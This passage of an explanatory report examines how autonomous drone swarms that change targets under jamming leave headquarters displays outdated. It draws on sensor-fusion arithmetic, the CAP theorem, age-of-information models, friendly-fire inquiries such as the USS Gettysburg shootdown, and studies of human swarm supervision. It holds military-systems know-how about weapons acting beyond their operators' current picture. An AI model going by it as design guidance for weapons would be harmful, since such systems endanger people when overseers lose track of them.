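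The software may also mix up the track numbers of two drones that pass close together. Other information is recorded under those numbers, so a target recorded for one drone would then be attributed to the other. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) describes two standard ways to handle this uncertainty. One updates a track with a weighted mixture of all the measurements that might belong to it. The other keeps several possible explanations until later measurements can distinguish between them. The second seems better for two drones that have just crossed, but a map with one symbol per drone has no obvious way to show uncertainty about which drone is which.

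The final failure is an old symbol that looks current. A display can keep B's symbol at its last reported position, or it can move the symbol along the last reported course. Li illustrates the second approach with an aeroplane that was over Shanghai an hour ago and has been heading west since, so it is probably near Wuhan by now. This works for airliners because they rarely turn round, but it works badly for a drone that leaves its course whenever it finds a better target. A symbol moving smoothly along the northern road also looks more convincing than one that has stopped.

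Some displays also show a whole formation as a single symbol, with the number of aircraft beside it. If three drones leave a formation of twelve, the symbol can still show the correct position and target while the count wrongly stays at 12.

### Counting one observation twice

Fusion can also make a display look more certain than the evidence allows. Engineers usually express a position's uncertainty as a variance, the average squared error. A variance of 100 square metres means a typical error of 10 metres.

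Suppose headquarters receives two estimates of the launcher's position, one from A and one from B, each with a variance of 100. If the two errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard rule is to add the reciprocals:

1 / (1/100 + 1/100) = 50

The typical error falls to about 7 metres. But if B never saw the launcher and only passed on what A had sent it, there is just one observation. The true variance is still 100 and the typical error still 10 metres, although the software reports a variance of 50. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, works through the same case with variances of 1. If a commander's rule allows a rocket strike near friendly infantry only when the typical error is under 8 metres, the software's figure of 7 metres meets the rule even though the true error is 10.

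More drones make this worse. If all twelve relay A's sighting and the software treats the messages as twelve observations, the stated variance drops to about 8, a typical error of less than 3 metres, even though no drone has made a second observation. The data can also circulate if headquarters sends the merged position back to the swarm, A's computer combines it with its own estimate, and A reports the result as new information. Engineers call this "rumor propagation" as well as double counting (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023, *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*).

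The same arithmetic applies to identifying the object, which may matter more than locating it to within a few metres. Suppose A's software is four times as likely to report "launcher" when the object is a launcher as when it is a trailer, and that the two were equally likely beforehand. One report makes the chance of a launcher 80 per cent. If the software counts that report twice, the figure rises to 94 per cent, which increases the risk that a trailer is attacked by mistake.

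Two estimates can share an error even when neither drone copied the other. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that sensors may rely on the same map or starting assumptions. If A and B both locate the launcher using a map that is off by 30 metres, their estimates will agree closely but both will be wrong.

A cautious method called covariance intersection avoids the false precision by taking a weighted average of the reciprocals, where the ordinary rule adds them in full. With half the weight on each estimate, the result is 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5/100) = 100, so the second report adds no confidence. The result is the same even when the second report really is independent and 50 would have been justified. Funk and colleagues found that the method is often too conservative for this reason, and they get tighter results by using what is known about which estimates are independent. That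 knowledge may be hard to keep up to date in a swarm that constantly loses and regains contact.

### Waiting for agreement or acting alone

When C flew behind the ridge, it could keep heading for its truck until it regained contact with the others, but the launcher might fire first. Or it could act on the information it had and risk duplicating B's attack. Better software cannot remove this choice while the link is down.

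Computer scientists know the problem from databases that keep copies of the same records on many machines. In 2000 Eric Brewer conjectured that such a system cannot guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of network splits all at once. Others later proved it, and the result became known as the CAP theorem. *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Lee, Akella and colleagues, 2023) describes consistency as agreement on the values of shared variables and availability as the ability to respond when somebody reads or changes them. *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2023) explains that, because nobody can rule out network splits, designers in practice choose which of the other two properties to give up.

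If every change of target needs an acknowledgement from headquarters, the display and the swarm's records stay in step, but the swarm cannot retarget under jamming. If the drones may switch first and report later, they can still retarget under jamming, but the display goes out of date. Anyone who buys a swarm for its ability to retarget without a link therefore accepts some desynchronisation.

The display involves a smaller version of the same choice. When the link drops, the software can blank the target line or mark it unknown, or it can keep the map fuller by continuing to show the last value it received.

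Real links are more often slow than dead. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) replaces the all-or-nothing split with a measured delay and derives an equation that connects delay, inconsistency and unavailability. Roughly, if messages take two seconds, the designer can make the drones wait two seconds, tolerate records that disagree for two seconds, or divide the two seconds between waiting and disagreement. If the delay grows without limit, so must the wait, the disagreement or both. On a good link, they may last only a second or two, which hardly matters to a patrol on foot, but after ten minutes of jamming they matter a great deal.

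The analogy with databases is imperfect. A bank's computer can decline withdrawals until the network recovers, which only annoys the customer. A drone in the air has no neutral way to wait, because it keeps using its battery and getting closer to something. Once the network recovers, a bank can also reverse a duplicate payment, which is impossible with an explosion. The theorem also covers only whether copies agree, not whether they are true. This matters less for a bank, because its records almost entirely determine an account balance, but a launcher's location doesn't depend on what the drones have recorded.

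Some computer scientists doubt that the CAP theorem is much help even with ordinary systems. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) proposes examining how sensitive each operation is to network delay. That approach suits swarms rather well, because commanders need to know which decisions at headquarters can tolerate a thirty-second delay.

### How old the picture is

The age of information is the time since the newest report on the display was true at its source. If that report left the drone at time G, the age at time t is t − G. The age grows by one second every second until a newer report arrives. *The Age of Information in Networks* (2018) explains that it then drops to the time the new report spent in transit. Plotted against time, the age forms a sawtooth.

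If a swarm reports every four minutes and each report takes 20 seconds to reach the task force, the age of the information on the task force's display climbs from 20 seconds to 4 minutes 20 seconds, then drops back when the next report arrives. The average age is 2 minutes 20 seconds. If each report takes another minute to reach the theatre headquarters, all three figures are a minute higher there, although both screens may show the same symbol in the same place.

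Age is easy to confuse with delay. The link in this example has a delay of only 20 seconds, a figure a supplier could honestly quote, but the picture is usually much older because it keeps ageing until the next report arrives. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes the two and defines peak age as the age just before a new report arrives. For an officer deciding whether to release a patrol, peak age is probably a better guide than average age, since the officer may look at the screen when the picture is oldest.

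More frequent reports lower the age of the information in the picture only up to a point. Once the drones send more than the link can carry, reports queue and arrive late. *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (2025) notes that packets travel fastest when a source sends very few of them, but the receiver's information then grows old between reports. The best rate lies between these extremes, and jamming lowers it by reducing the link's capacity.

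### Twenty-four drones and three minutes of silence

The age of a report is more useful when staff can use it to estimate how much of the display is wrong. In an invented example, each of 24 drones in a swarm changes its target once every five minutes on average, at random and independently of the others. All 24 assignments were correct in the last report, and nothing has arrived since.

The rate of change, r, is one-fifth of a change per minute, or 0.2. To find the chance that a drone has kept its target for t minutes, divide that time into n short slices. The chance of no change in one slice is about 1 − rt/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − rt/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt), where exp is the exponential function. The expected share of outdated assignments is everything else:

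1 − exp(−rt)

After 30 seconds, rt is 0.1 and the share is about 10 per cent, or 2 of 24 drones. After three minutes, rt is 0.6 and the share is 45 per cent, or 11 drones.

The time t has to start at the moment the report was true. If a report spent a minute in transit and arrived 30 seconds ago, an officer who counts from its arrival will expect 2 wrong assignments, when the right estimate is 6.

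An average of two wrong lines out of 24 is a problem because the officer doesn't know which two are wrong. The chance that every line is still right is much lower than one would expect from that average, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the drones change independently. The last column of the table drops that assumption and has the whole swarm switch together, still once every five minutes on average.

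| Time since the report was true | Expected outdated assignments, out of 24 | Chance that all 24 are right, if drones change independently | Chance that all 24 are right, if the swarm switches together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2 | 9% | 90% |
| 1 minute | 4 | 0.8% | 82% |
| 3 minutes | 11 | less than one in a million | 55% |
| 5 minutes | 15 | practically zero | 37% |

The expected number of outdated assignments after three minutes is the same in both cases, about 11 of 24, but it is not a useful forecast when all the drones change targets together. In that case, there is a 55 per cent chance that no assignment is outdated and a 45 per cent chance that all 24 are. A commander who takes "11 of 24" to mean that about half the drones are still attacking the northern column will always be wrong, and nearly half the time no drones will be attacking it.

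Switching together has one advantage for headquarters. If one drone gets a message through and reports a new target, staff can assume that the other 23 have changed as well. If the drones switched independently, the same message would let staff correct only that drone's line.

Real swarms would probably fall between these extremes. When B leaves its truck for the launcher, C may take over the truck, and another drone may then cover for C, so one discovery can change several assignments at once. If the 24 drones worked in four groups of six, with each group switching as a unit, the display would have a 9 per cent chance of being entirely right after three minutes and a 4 per cent chance of being entirely wrong.

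The formula also counts a drone's displayed target as wrong once the drone has changed target, even if it later changes back. This hardly matters when there are many possible targets. But if each drone only alternates between two, some will have returned to the target on the display, and the expected number of wrong assignments after three minutes falls from 11 to about 8.

The assumption of a steady rate is harder to defend than any of this. Drones change targets because they find something, so r may be close to zero for half an hour over empty fields and then jump when a column comes into view. An average taken from quiet flights would badly understate the risk once targets appear. The enemy forces that the drones find are also likely to be the ones jamming them, so reports may stop at about the time the drones start to switch. If r rises to one change per minute during a three-minute silence,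 23 of the 24 assignments are expected to be outdated.

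## What friendly-fire accidents show about wrong pictures

Accidents are better evidence of what people do when they believe out-of-date target lines on a display than a formula, which can only estimate how many lines are out of date. There appears to be no published investigation of an accident in which a swarm changed its own targets. The nearest cases involve people who fired on friendly aircraft, so they are evidence about shared pictures, not swarms.

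### The night the Gettysburg fired on its own jets

Early on 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier it was protecting, the USS Harry S. Truman. One missile hit. The Navy released a redacted 152-page report in December 2025. The fullest accounts of the report are The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and a timeline in Air Force Times, which puts the shooting just before midnight on 21 December because it uses GMT.

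The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier strike group, although it had been back in the Red Sea for only three days. At about 5 p.m. the group launched air strikes on the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen. The cruiser's crew had taken no part in planning the strikes, and some of the units involved never received the air wing's air defence briefing. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. the group lost Link 16, the radio network ships and aircraft use to exchange positions and identities.

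The Houthis struck back sooner than the cruiser's crew expected, and commanders switched some jets from the strike to defending the fleet. The captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him and that he called his superiors that night with concerns. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and heard reports of more drones in the air.

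As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. The Washington Times (2025) adds that, during the return, a new shift took over the ship's combat information centre, where the crew tracks contacts and controls weapons. The new operators did not know that the ship's identification system was faulty. Their screens showed the jets as "unknown", and the ship's team mistook the first one for a Houthi cruise missile.

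The ship fired at 11:25. The first jet, a Super Hornet fitted out as a tanker, was on its approach to the carrier. Its two crew members assumed the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. Both survived. About a minute later a second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another Super Hornet. The team also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

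The strike group received evidence of its mistake at 11:25, the same minute as the first shot. Its lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the group had taken for an enemy missile, and a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone also reports calls to cease fire, presumably from somebody else, that people ignored or did not hear. The captain's order came far too late for the two jets already under fire, though it could still have helped the third.

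### Faults in the equipment

The most important fault was in the Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system. It sends an aircraft a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically sends back a coded reply. On the Gettysburg the system failed intermittently. It displayed stale replies, left out replies in an encrypted mode, and failed to match replies to the tracks in a second network, which merges radar data from several ships and aircraft.

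An intermittent fault like this is probably more dangerous than a dead screen, because a crew that sees the system work in the afternoon has some reason to trust it at midnight. A missing reply could also have at least three explanations: the aircraft may be hostile, it may be friendly with a broken transponder, or it may have replied to a ship that failed to display the answer. The tag "unknown" accurately described what the crew could learn from the system, and the damage came from then identifying the aircraft as a cruise missile.

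Link 16 had been deteriorating for weeks, and investigators listed a problem with the messages each aircraft on the network sends to report its own position and identity. But the long outage that evening ended more than two hours before the ship fired, so the outage alone cannot explain the shooting.

Two other sources of data were weaker than usual. The Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft that should have given the group an independent view, was having trouble with its radar.

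A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was not confined to cruisers and existed "across the board". The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting the Aegis combat system, which links the radars and weapons on these ships.

### Failures by the crew and its commanders

People on the ship knew that the IFF and Link 16 were unreliable but did not properly report the problems up the chain of command. The strike group left the IFF failures largely unaddressed. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. The crew therefore had a wrong picture of its own equipment as well as of the sky.

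The Gettysburg and the rest of the group had also practised little together. The cruiser operated with the group on seven of the 45 days before the accident. Over the deployment, the cruiser and the carrier were apart for nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea. One official on the group's staff complained that their joint training at sea had lasted only two days, with no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

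The investigators' harshest finding was that the decision to fire was wrong given the "totality of information available" to the captain. The Washington Times quotes the report as finding "multiple data points" from which the operators should have known the jets were friendly. The redactions make a full list impossible, but the published timeline includes some clues. The carrier was recovering aircraft, the first jet was on its approach, and the second was following it in. Someone on the cruiser could have asked the carrier which aircraft were still in the air.

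The investigators also found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy calls this kind of help "forceful backup", which means that subordinates keep speaking up when a senior officer seems to be making a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology, and that they called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent".

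They did not blame him alone, concluding that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the group. Hodges handed over the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times describes the change as the end of a standard two-year tour, though some accounts say the Navy "relieved" him, which sounds like a dismissal. The Navy says it took action against all the operators involved. Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes an official who said the action could range from loss of a watch qualification to proceedings under military law.

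### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

More aircraft were lost in the Kuwait case, but much less is known about it. On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait within a short time. All six crew members ejected and survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said the fighters went down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said Kuwait had acknowledged the incident.

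The phrase "air defenses" can cover fighters as well as missile batteries on the ground, though many readers took it to mean only the batteries. A day later, people familiar with the episode told the magazine of the US Air & Space Forces Association that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. Its report, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, points to at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, relays a Wall Street Journal account that one Kuwaiti jet may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* also blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. Central Command declined to comment.

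According to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026), official data from the Congressional Research Service list all three jets as lost to friendly fire, which supports the broad description. But neither government appears to have published the inquiry's findings by early December 2026, and those findings would be needed to establish what the person who fired saw and believed.

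That gap limits what we can learn from the case. If a ground battery had fired, a wrong symbol on a radar screen would be the obvious explanation, but a fighter pilot has other ways to check. A former US Air Force pilot told the magazine that the normal procedure is to interrogate the other aircraft's transponder and, without a friendly reply, to go and look at it. He inferred from the crews' survival that the missiles were probably small heat-seeking ones fired from behind, which would suggest fairly short range. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. The shooter may have had a wrong picture, or he may have ignored a correct one in the confusion. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, and everyone was tense.

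In the newest case, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and its pilot survived. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary finding that another US aircraft had targeted it incorrectly. The statement does not give that aircraft's type, and it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16. The full investigation is continuing.

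### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq more closely resemble the problem with swarms, because software made the wrong identification. The Patriot is an American ground-based missile system whose computer classifies what its radar detects. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the sequence of events.

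The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight for the battery. The crew interrogated the aircraft and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The rules allowed this, and Central Command's investigation reached a similar conclusion, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

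The British board of inquiry found several causes, none of them sufficient alone. The classification criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a descending jet fitted them, because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than the ones Iraq might have. The Tornado's IFF transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The crew could use the procedures for flying home without IFF only if they knew it had failed. There is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission.

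The battery was also cut off from the wider picture. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought a better view of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft without working IFF. It also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, if the crew had waited.

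Patriots later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military investigation traced the shootdown to operators at two batteries. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy battery.

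The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined all three. It found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that the air defence systems did not share and match their tracks as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board also criticised the systems' largely automatic operation and the training of operators to trust the software. That approach made sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

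Those numbers are a problem even for very good software. Suppose, for illustration, that it mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. That gives about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so roughly three alarms in ten are false. If it mistakes one sortie in 1,000, there are 41 false alarms, and about four alarms in five are false. An operator who has heard, correctly, that the software is 99.9 per cent accurate would trust its missile alarms far too much.

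### Whether poor training explains the Gettysburg case

The Navy's official account of the Gettysburg shooting, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a lack of integrated training, forceful backup and cohesion. It does not mention broken equipment. On that reading, the case is mainly about preparing crews and has little to do with the operating picture.

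This view has better support than a press release. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting, and the IFF software fault was widespread. Yet the report on the Kuwaiti F/A-18 listed only two known episodes in 15 months of friendly fire bringing down US fighters in the Middle East, one involving the Gettysburg and the other Kuwait. Most crews evidently managed with imperfect equipment. Their task may have been easier, though, since few ships had to tell returning jets from incoming missiles within days of rejoining their group.

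If the IFF had worked, the screen would have shown the jets as friendly, and even a badly prepared crew would have been unlikely to shoot at them. If the IFF had still been broken but the new shift had known about it, they could have treated the missing replies as meaningless and checked by voice. Either change would probably have saved the aircraft, so it makes little sense to ask which cause explains most of the accident. In their conclusion, the investigators cited deficiencies in the IFF, Link 16 and the crews' proficiency. The Navy responded with software repairs and 15 training initiatives.

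The two explanations also overlap, because a large part of the crew's error was not knowing how bad its picture was. Better missile drills would not have fixed that, but a two-sentence briefing at the change of shift might have. The training argument seems right about who could have stopped the shot, but wrong if it implies that the faulty picture was incidental.

The Tornado case makes it harder to rely on training in general. The Ministry of Defence described the Patriot crew as fully trained, and they followed the rules. The problem was that their training had covered generic threats and not false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had atrophied. A crew can meet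 every standard and still be unprepared for a wrong symbol if the standards are based on the assumption that the symbols are right.

### What carries over to swarms

Of the problems in these accidents, silent failure applies most directly to swarms. The Tornado's navigator checked his switches and saw nothing wrong, and the Gettysburg's new shift didn't know that its IFF was failing. In both cases, people took a missing reply as a sign that the aircraft was hostile. Staff watching a swarm are likely to make the opposite assumption and take a missing report as a sign that nothing has changed. Both assumptions work well until the equipment fails or an enemy jams it. After the Tornado accident, the head of RAF Strike Command asked for a two-way IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure, so that a missing reply would no longer be ambiguous.

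The problem of trusting a displayed identity also applies to swarms. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile but couldn't tell from it how loose the criteria behind it were. A headquarters that receives the word "launcher" from a drone, without the image, is in much the same position. But the Patriot crew had a minute in which they could have doubted the symbol, whereas if a swarm acts on its own label, staff may not see the word until after the drones have turned to attack, or after the explosion.

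Late correction may be a worse problem with swarms. In the Gettysburg shooting, the strike group's staff had the right information within a minute but still took almost five minutes to produce an order. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about eight kilometres in that time. The Navy also had working radios. If jamming has cut the link to a swarm, the drones won't receive the right order, however quickly the staff issues it.

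The order of events in these cases does not carry over to autonomous retargeting. In the Gettysburg and Tornado shootings, the picture was wrong first, and a person then decided to fire at a single track. In autonomous retargeting, the drones change targets first, which makes the picture wrong, and harm follows when somebody relies on it, for example by sending a patrol down the southern road. The accidents are therefore good evidence of how people treat a wrong symbol, but not of how often a swarm would create one.

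A headquarters with a silent swarm also needs a different kind of information than the Gettysburg's crew did. The crew needed to identify an aircraft, and they could have done so with any one of three things already within reach: a transponder reply, a flight schedule or a call to the carrier. The headquarters needs to know what its own weapons are about to attack, and that may be recorded only on the drones.

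The main remedy from 2003 would not transfer easily to swarms either. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of Patriot batteries, which is practical when the operators sit beside the launcher. Operators can oversee and control a swarm this way only while their link to it works.

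## What experiments show about people supervising swarms

An accurate display of the drones' turn could have protected the patrol only if the operations officer had also seen in time that the turn affected the patrol. Experiments and field trials give some evidence of how well people keep track of a swarm when the information is on the screen.

People can understand a situation well and still get poor results. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research on pilots of a new fighter aircraft. The pilots knew more about the situation around them, but their missions went less well than they should have. They had not fully adapted their tactics to what they knew, and the measures of performance were poorly suited to combat.

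### Measuring what a person knows

Researchers have two common ways to measure situational awareness. One is the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter freezes a simulation partway through, hides the screen and asks questions about it. The questions can cover all three of Endsley's levels: where the drones are, which of them threaten the patrol, and where they will be in thirty seconds. The answers are easy to score because the experimenter can check them against the simulation.

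SAGAT tests only what the experimenter thought to ask about. If every question concerned position, a person could get full marks without knowing what any drone was attacking. People also lose marks for forgetting a detail even if they know exactly where on the screen to find it. SAGAT can't be used in a real battle, because the action has to be paused for the questions.

The alternative is to have people rate themselves. The situation awareness rating technique (SART) uses ten ratings from 1 to 7, usually given after the task. Three concern how well the person understood the situation (U), three how much attention it demanded (D), and four how much attention the person had to give (S). The overall score is:

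U − (D − S)

Someone who rates understanding at 16, demand at 12 and supply at 18 scores 22. If the swarm goes quiet and demand drops to 6, the score rises to 28, although the person has learned nothing new. If jamming caused the silence and the drones are changing targets during it, the score rises even as awareness gets worse, because people can't lower their ratings for changes they don't know they have missed.

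### Thirty-one people and twenty robots

Wattearachchi and colleagues used both methods. They gave 31 adults a tablet showing 20 simulated robots searching for the source of a signal. The robots could find the source by themselves but could not detect dangerous areas, which disabled any robot that entered them. Messages told the participant where these areas were. The participant could tap squares on the map to keep robots out, or swipe to push nearby robots in a chosen direction.

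The danger appeared at scattered points, moved from square to square like an enemy patrol, or spread like a fire. Every participant did all three versions twice. Each task lasted five minutes and paused twice, with 14 questions each time. The main measure of success was how close the centre of the surviving group came to the target.

Practice had mixed effects. With scattered dangers, the median distance fell from 7.8 metres on the first attempt to 2.5 on the second. With moving dangers, it rose from 2.4 to 9.5. The change with spreading dangers was not statistically significant. Participants rated their understanding higher the second time in the scattered and spreading versions, but their overall scores on the questions did not change significantly in any version.

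On the second attempt, people who answered more questions correctly tended to bring the robots closer to the target. The correlation was −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect match between higher scores and shorter distances. Scores for knowing where things were (−0.64) and predicting what would happen next (−0.60) correlated more strongly with distance than scores for understanding what the situation meant (−0.32). Self-ratings did not correlate significantly with distance.

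The relationship between the two measures of awareness is unclear. Wattearachchi and colleagues print a correlation of −0.51, which would mean that people who knew more tended to rate themselves lower, but they state the opposite in the text. Either way, a commander should not rely heavily on an operator's answer to "do you have a good picture?"

The other correlations need some caution too. The researchers focused on the second attempt partly because it produced more significant correlations, and choosing data that way tends to make a result look stronger than it is. Skill with tablets might also have improved both the answers and the steering.

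The larger problem with applying the study to swarms that retarget is that its participants had information the robots lacked, whereas drones that find a new target have information their commander lacks. All 20 robots also looked for the same thing throughout, so the study could not test whether participants would notice a change of target.

### The DARPA interface

The largest trials with real vehicles are now several years old. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET in which two teams built swarms for mock urban battles. It ended with a field exercise at Fort Campbell, an American army base, in November 2021.

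*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the interface that the Northrop Grumman team built. The operator gives orders by drawing on a map. A circle, for example, might tell several drones to scan an area from above. Each vehicle appears as an icon whose colour gives its status: green for idle, blue for working on a task, red for disabled by the operator. Orange means either that the vehicle has been knocked out or that the software has received nothing from it for seven seconds, so a jammed drone and a destroyed one are the same colour. A smaller symbol inside the icon shows the vehicle's current task or, confusingly, one it has already finished.

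Discoveries appear as standard military symbols, with a red sphere around anything dangerous. The commander can also open a list of intelligence messages, which sorts unread messages by priority and requires a response to confirm that each has been read. Clicking a link in a message moves the view to the relevant location. Requiring a response is better than changing a symbol without notice, because the software records that someone responded. That doesn't show that they understood, since a commander could clear thirty unread messages in a minute without absorbing them.

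The interface also shows the age of some information, which many displays do badly. Places that no vehicle's camera has covered are dark brown. They appear in full colour when a camera covers them, then fade to magenta over twenty minutes. A road last covered four minutes ago would be a fifth of the way to magenta, which is probably too slight a change to make an officer worry about a fast drone. The colour also doesn't show whether the plan to attack the road is still current.

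In the Northrop Grumman system, the command post usually knew which vehicle was doing which task, because vehicles submitted bids and its central software chose among them. The team also tried a decentralised version from Heron Systems, in which vehicles could take on tasks while out of direct contact with the command post. That is much closer to autonomous retargeting, but Taranta and colleagues did no user study of either version. They say the operator kept "sufficient situation awareness", which is a judgement based on experience in the field.

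### How one person can run 174 vehicles

At Fort Campbell, one Northrop Grumman operator controlled 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles at once. Earlier research had put the limit at eight to twelve robots. Engineers estimate such limits with a ratio called fan-out:

(neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person takes to instruct it. If a drone can work alone for 290 seconds and an order takes 10, one person can keep 30 drones busy. If each order goes to ten drones at once, it takes one second per drone, and one person can keep 291 busy. Oregon State University quotes Julie Adams, who studied the other OFFSET team, as comparing the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

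Fan-out measures how many vehicles a person can keep busy, not how many the person can keep track of. Letting drones choose new targets would lengthen their neglect time, which is how long they can work without the operator's attention, and so raise fan-out. But the operator would know less about what the drones were doing.

The single operator also had help from a separate commander who made the plan, an engineer who monitored the vehicles' condition, an officer who ran the launch area, and eight or nine people who handled the machines.

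Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Two commanders took turns running the second team's swarm through a virtual-reality headset. The researchers estimated workload every five seconds using data from a chest strap, a microphone and a noise meter. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3 per cent) were in the overload range.

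That figure is less reliable than it seems. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so instead of measuring visual workload, the researchers used an average from a model of a different task, supervising a single aircraft. This is a large omission for a job that involves looking at a display for three hours. The noise meter also malfunctioned in every shift.

Giving orders caused overload, but a good deal of the strain came from finding out what the swarm was doing. The highest workload estimate of the exercise came when a commander was trying to work out which drones were stuck over the launch area, and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been knocked out. Later in the same shift, the commander was overloaded for more than three and a half minutes while counting the vehicles still active.

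### Watching, trusting and taking over

A person who only watches a machine tends to lose track of what it is doing. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, describe this problem for a swarm of surveillance drones around a small military base. While everything is normal, the drones plan their own flights and decide what to report, so the base commander has little to do and little awareness. When something unusual happens, the commander has to catch up and decide quickly. This account is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about a design, not on measurement.

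The OFFSET figures cannot confirm this, because none of the 12,181 estimates fell into the underload range, even when one commander was waiting for the other to launch the mission. A headquarters might have far less to do, and for longer, while it waits for a silent swarm to finish its mission. An alert for unusual events might not help much, since a drone that switches to a better target is working as designed, and its software may not flag the change as unusual.

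Overtrust means accepting an automated output without the checking it deserves. The strongest evidence of it in military practice still comes from the Patriot batteries of 2003, whose crews had learned to trust their software. In the OFFSET swarm trials, by contrast, one commander stopped trusting the software that assigned vehicles, because it drew on both real and simulated drones, and launching a real one by mistake could have injured people in the launch area. The commander had to pick vehicles by hand, which one of the pair called "not only tedious, but error prone". This left the commander no attention for anything else.

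Both commanders had helped build the system and knew how it failed. Soldiers who receive it as finished equipment might well trust it more. Neither Adams and colleagues nor Wattearachchi and colleagues tested for overtrust, so its effect on swarm supervisors is inferred from other weapons.

People may keep relying on a display even when they know it is wrong. One commander recalled that when data from the vehicles fell at least half a minute behind, the team kept assigning tasks even though they knew the software's picture was inaccurate. "We were flying blind," the commander said. The team had a mission to run and no better information, and a headquarters under jamming would probably see its position the same way.

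Taking back control is hardest when the person first has to work out what has happened. On a windy day at Fort Campbell, the commander started a mission at 13:31, but the headset received no updates from the vehicles. Soon after take-off, drones of one type began falling out of the sky. Colleagues outside could see the problem and urged the commander, who could not see it, to recall the rest. The commander could not issue orders until the data returned, and began the recall at 13:37.

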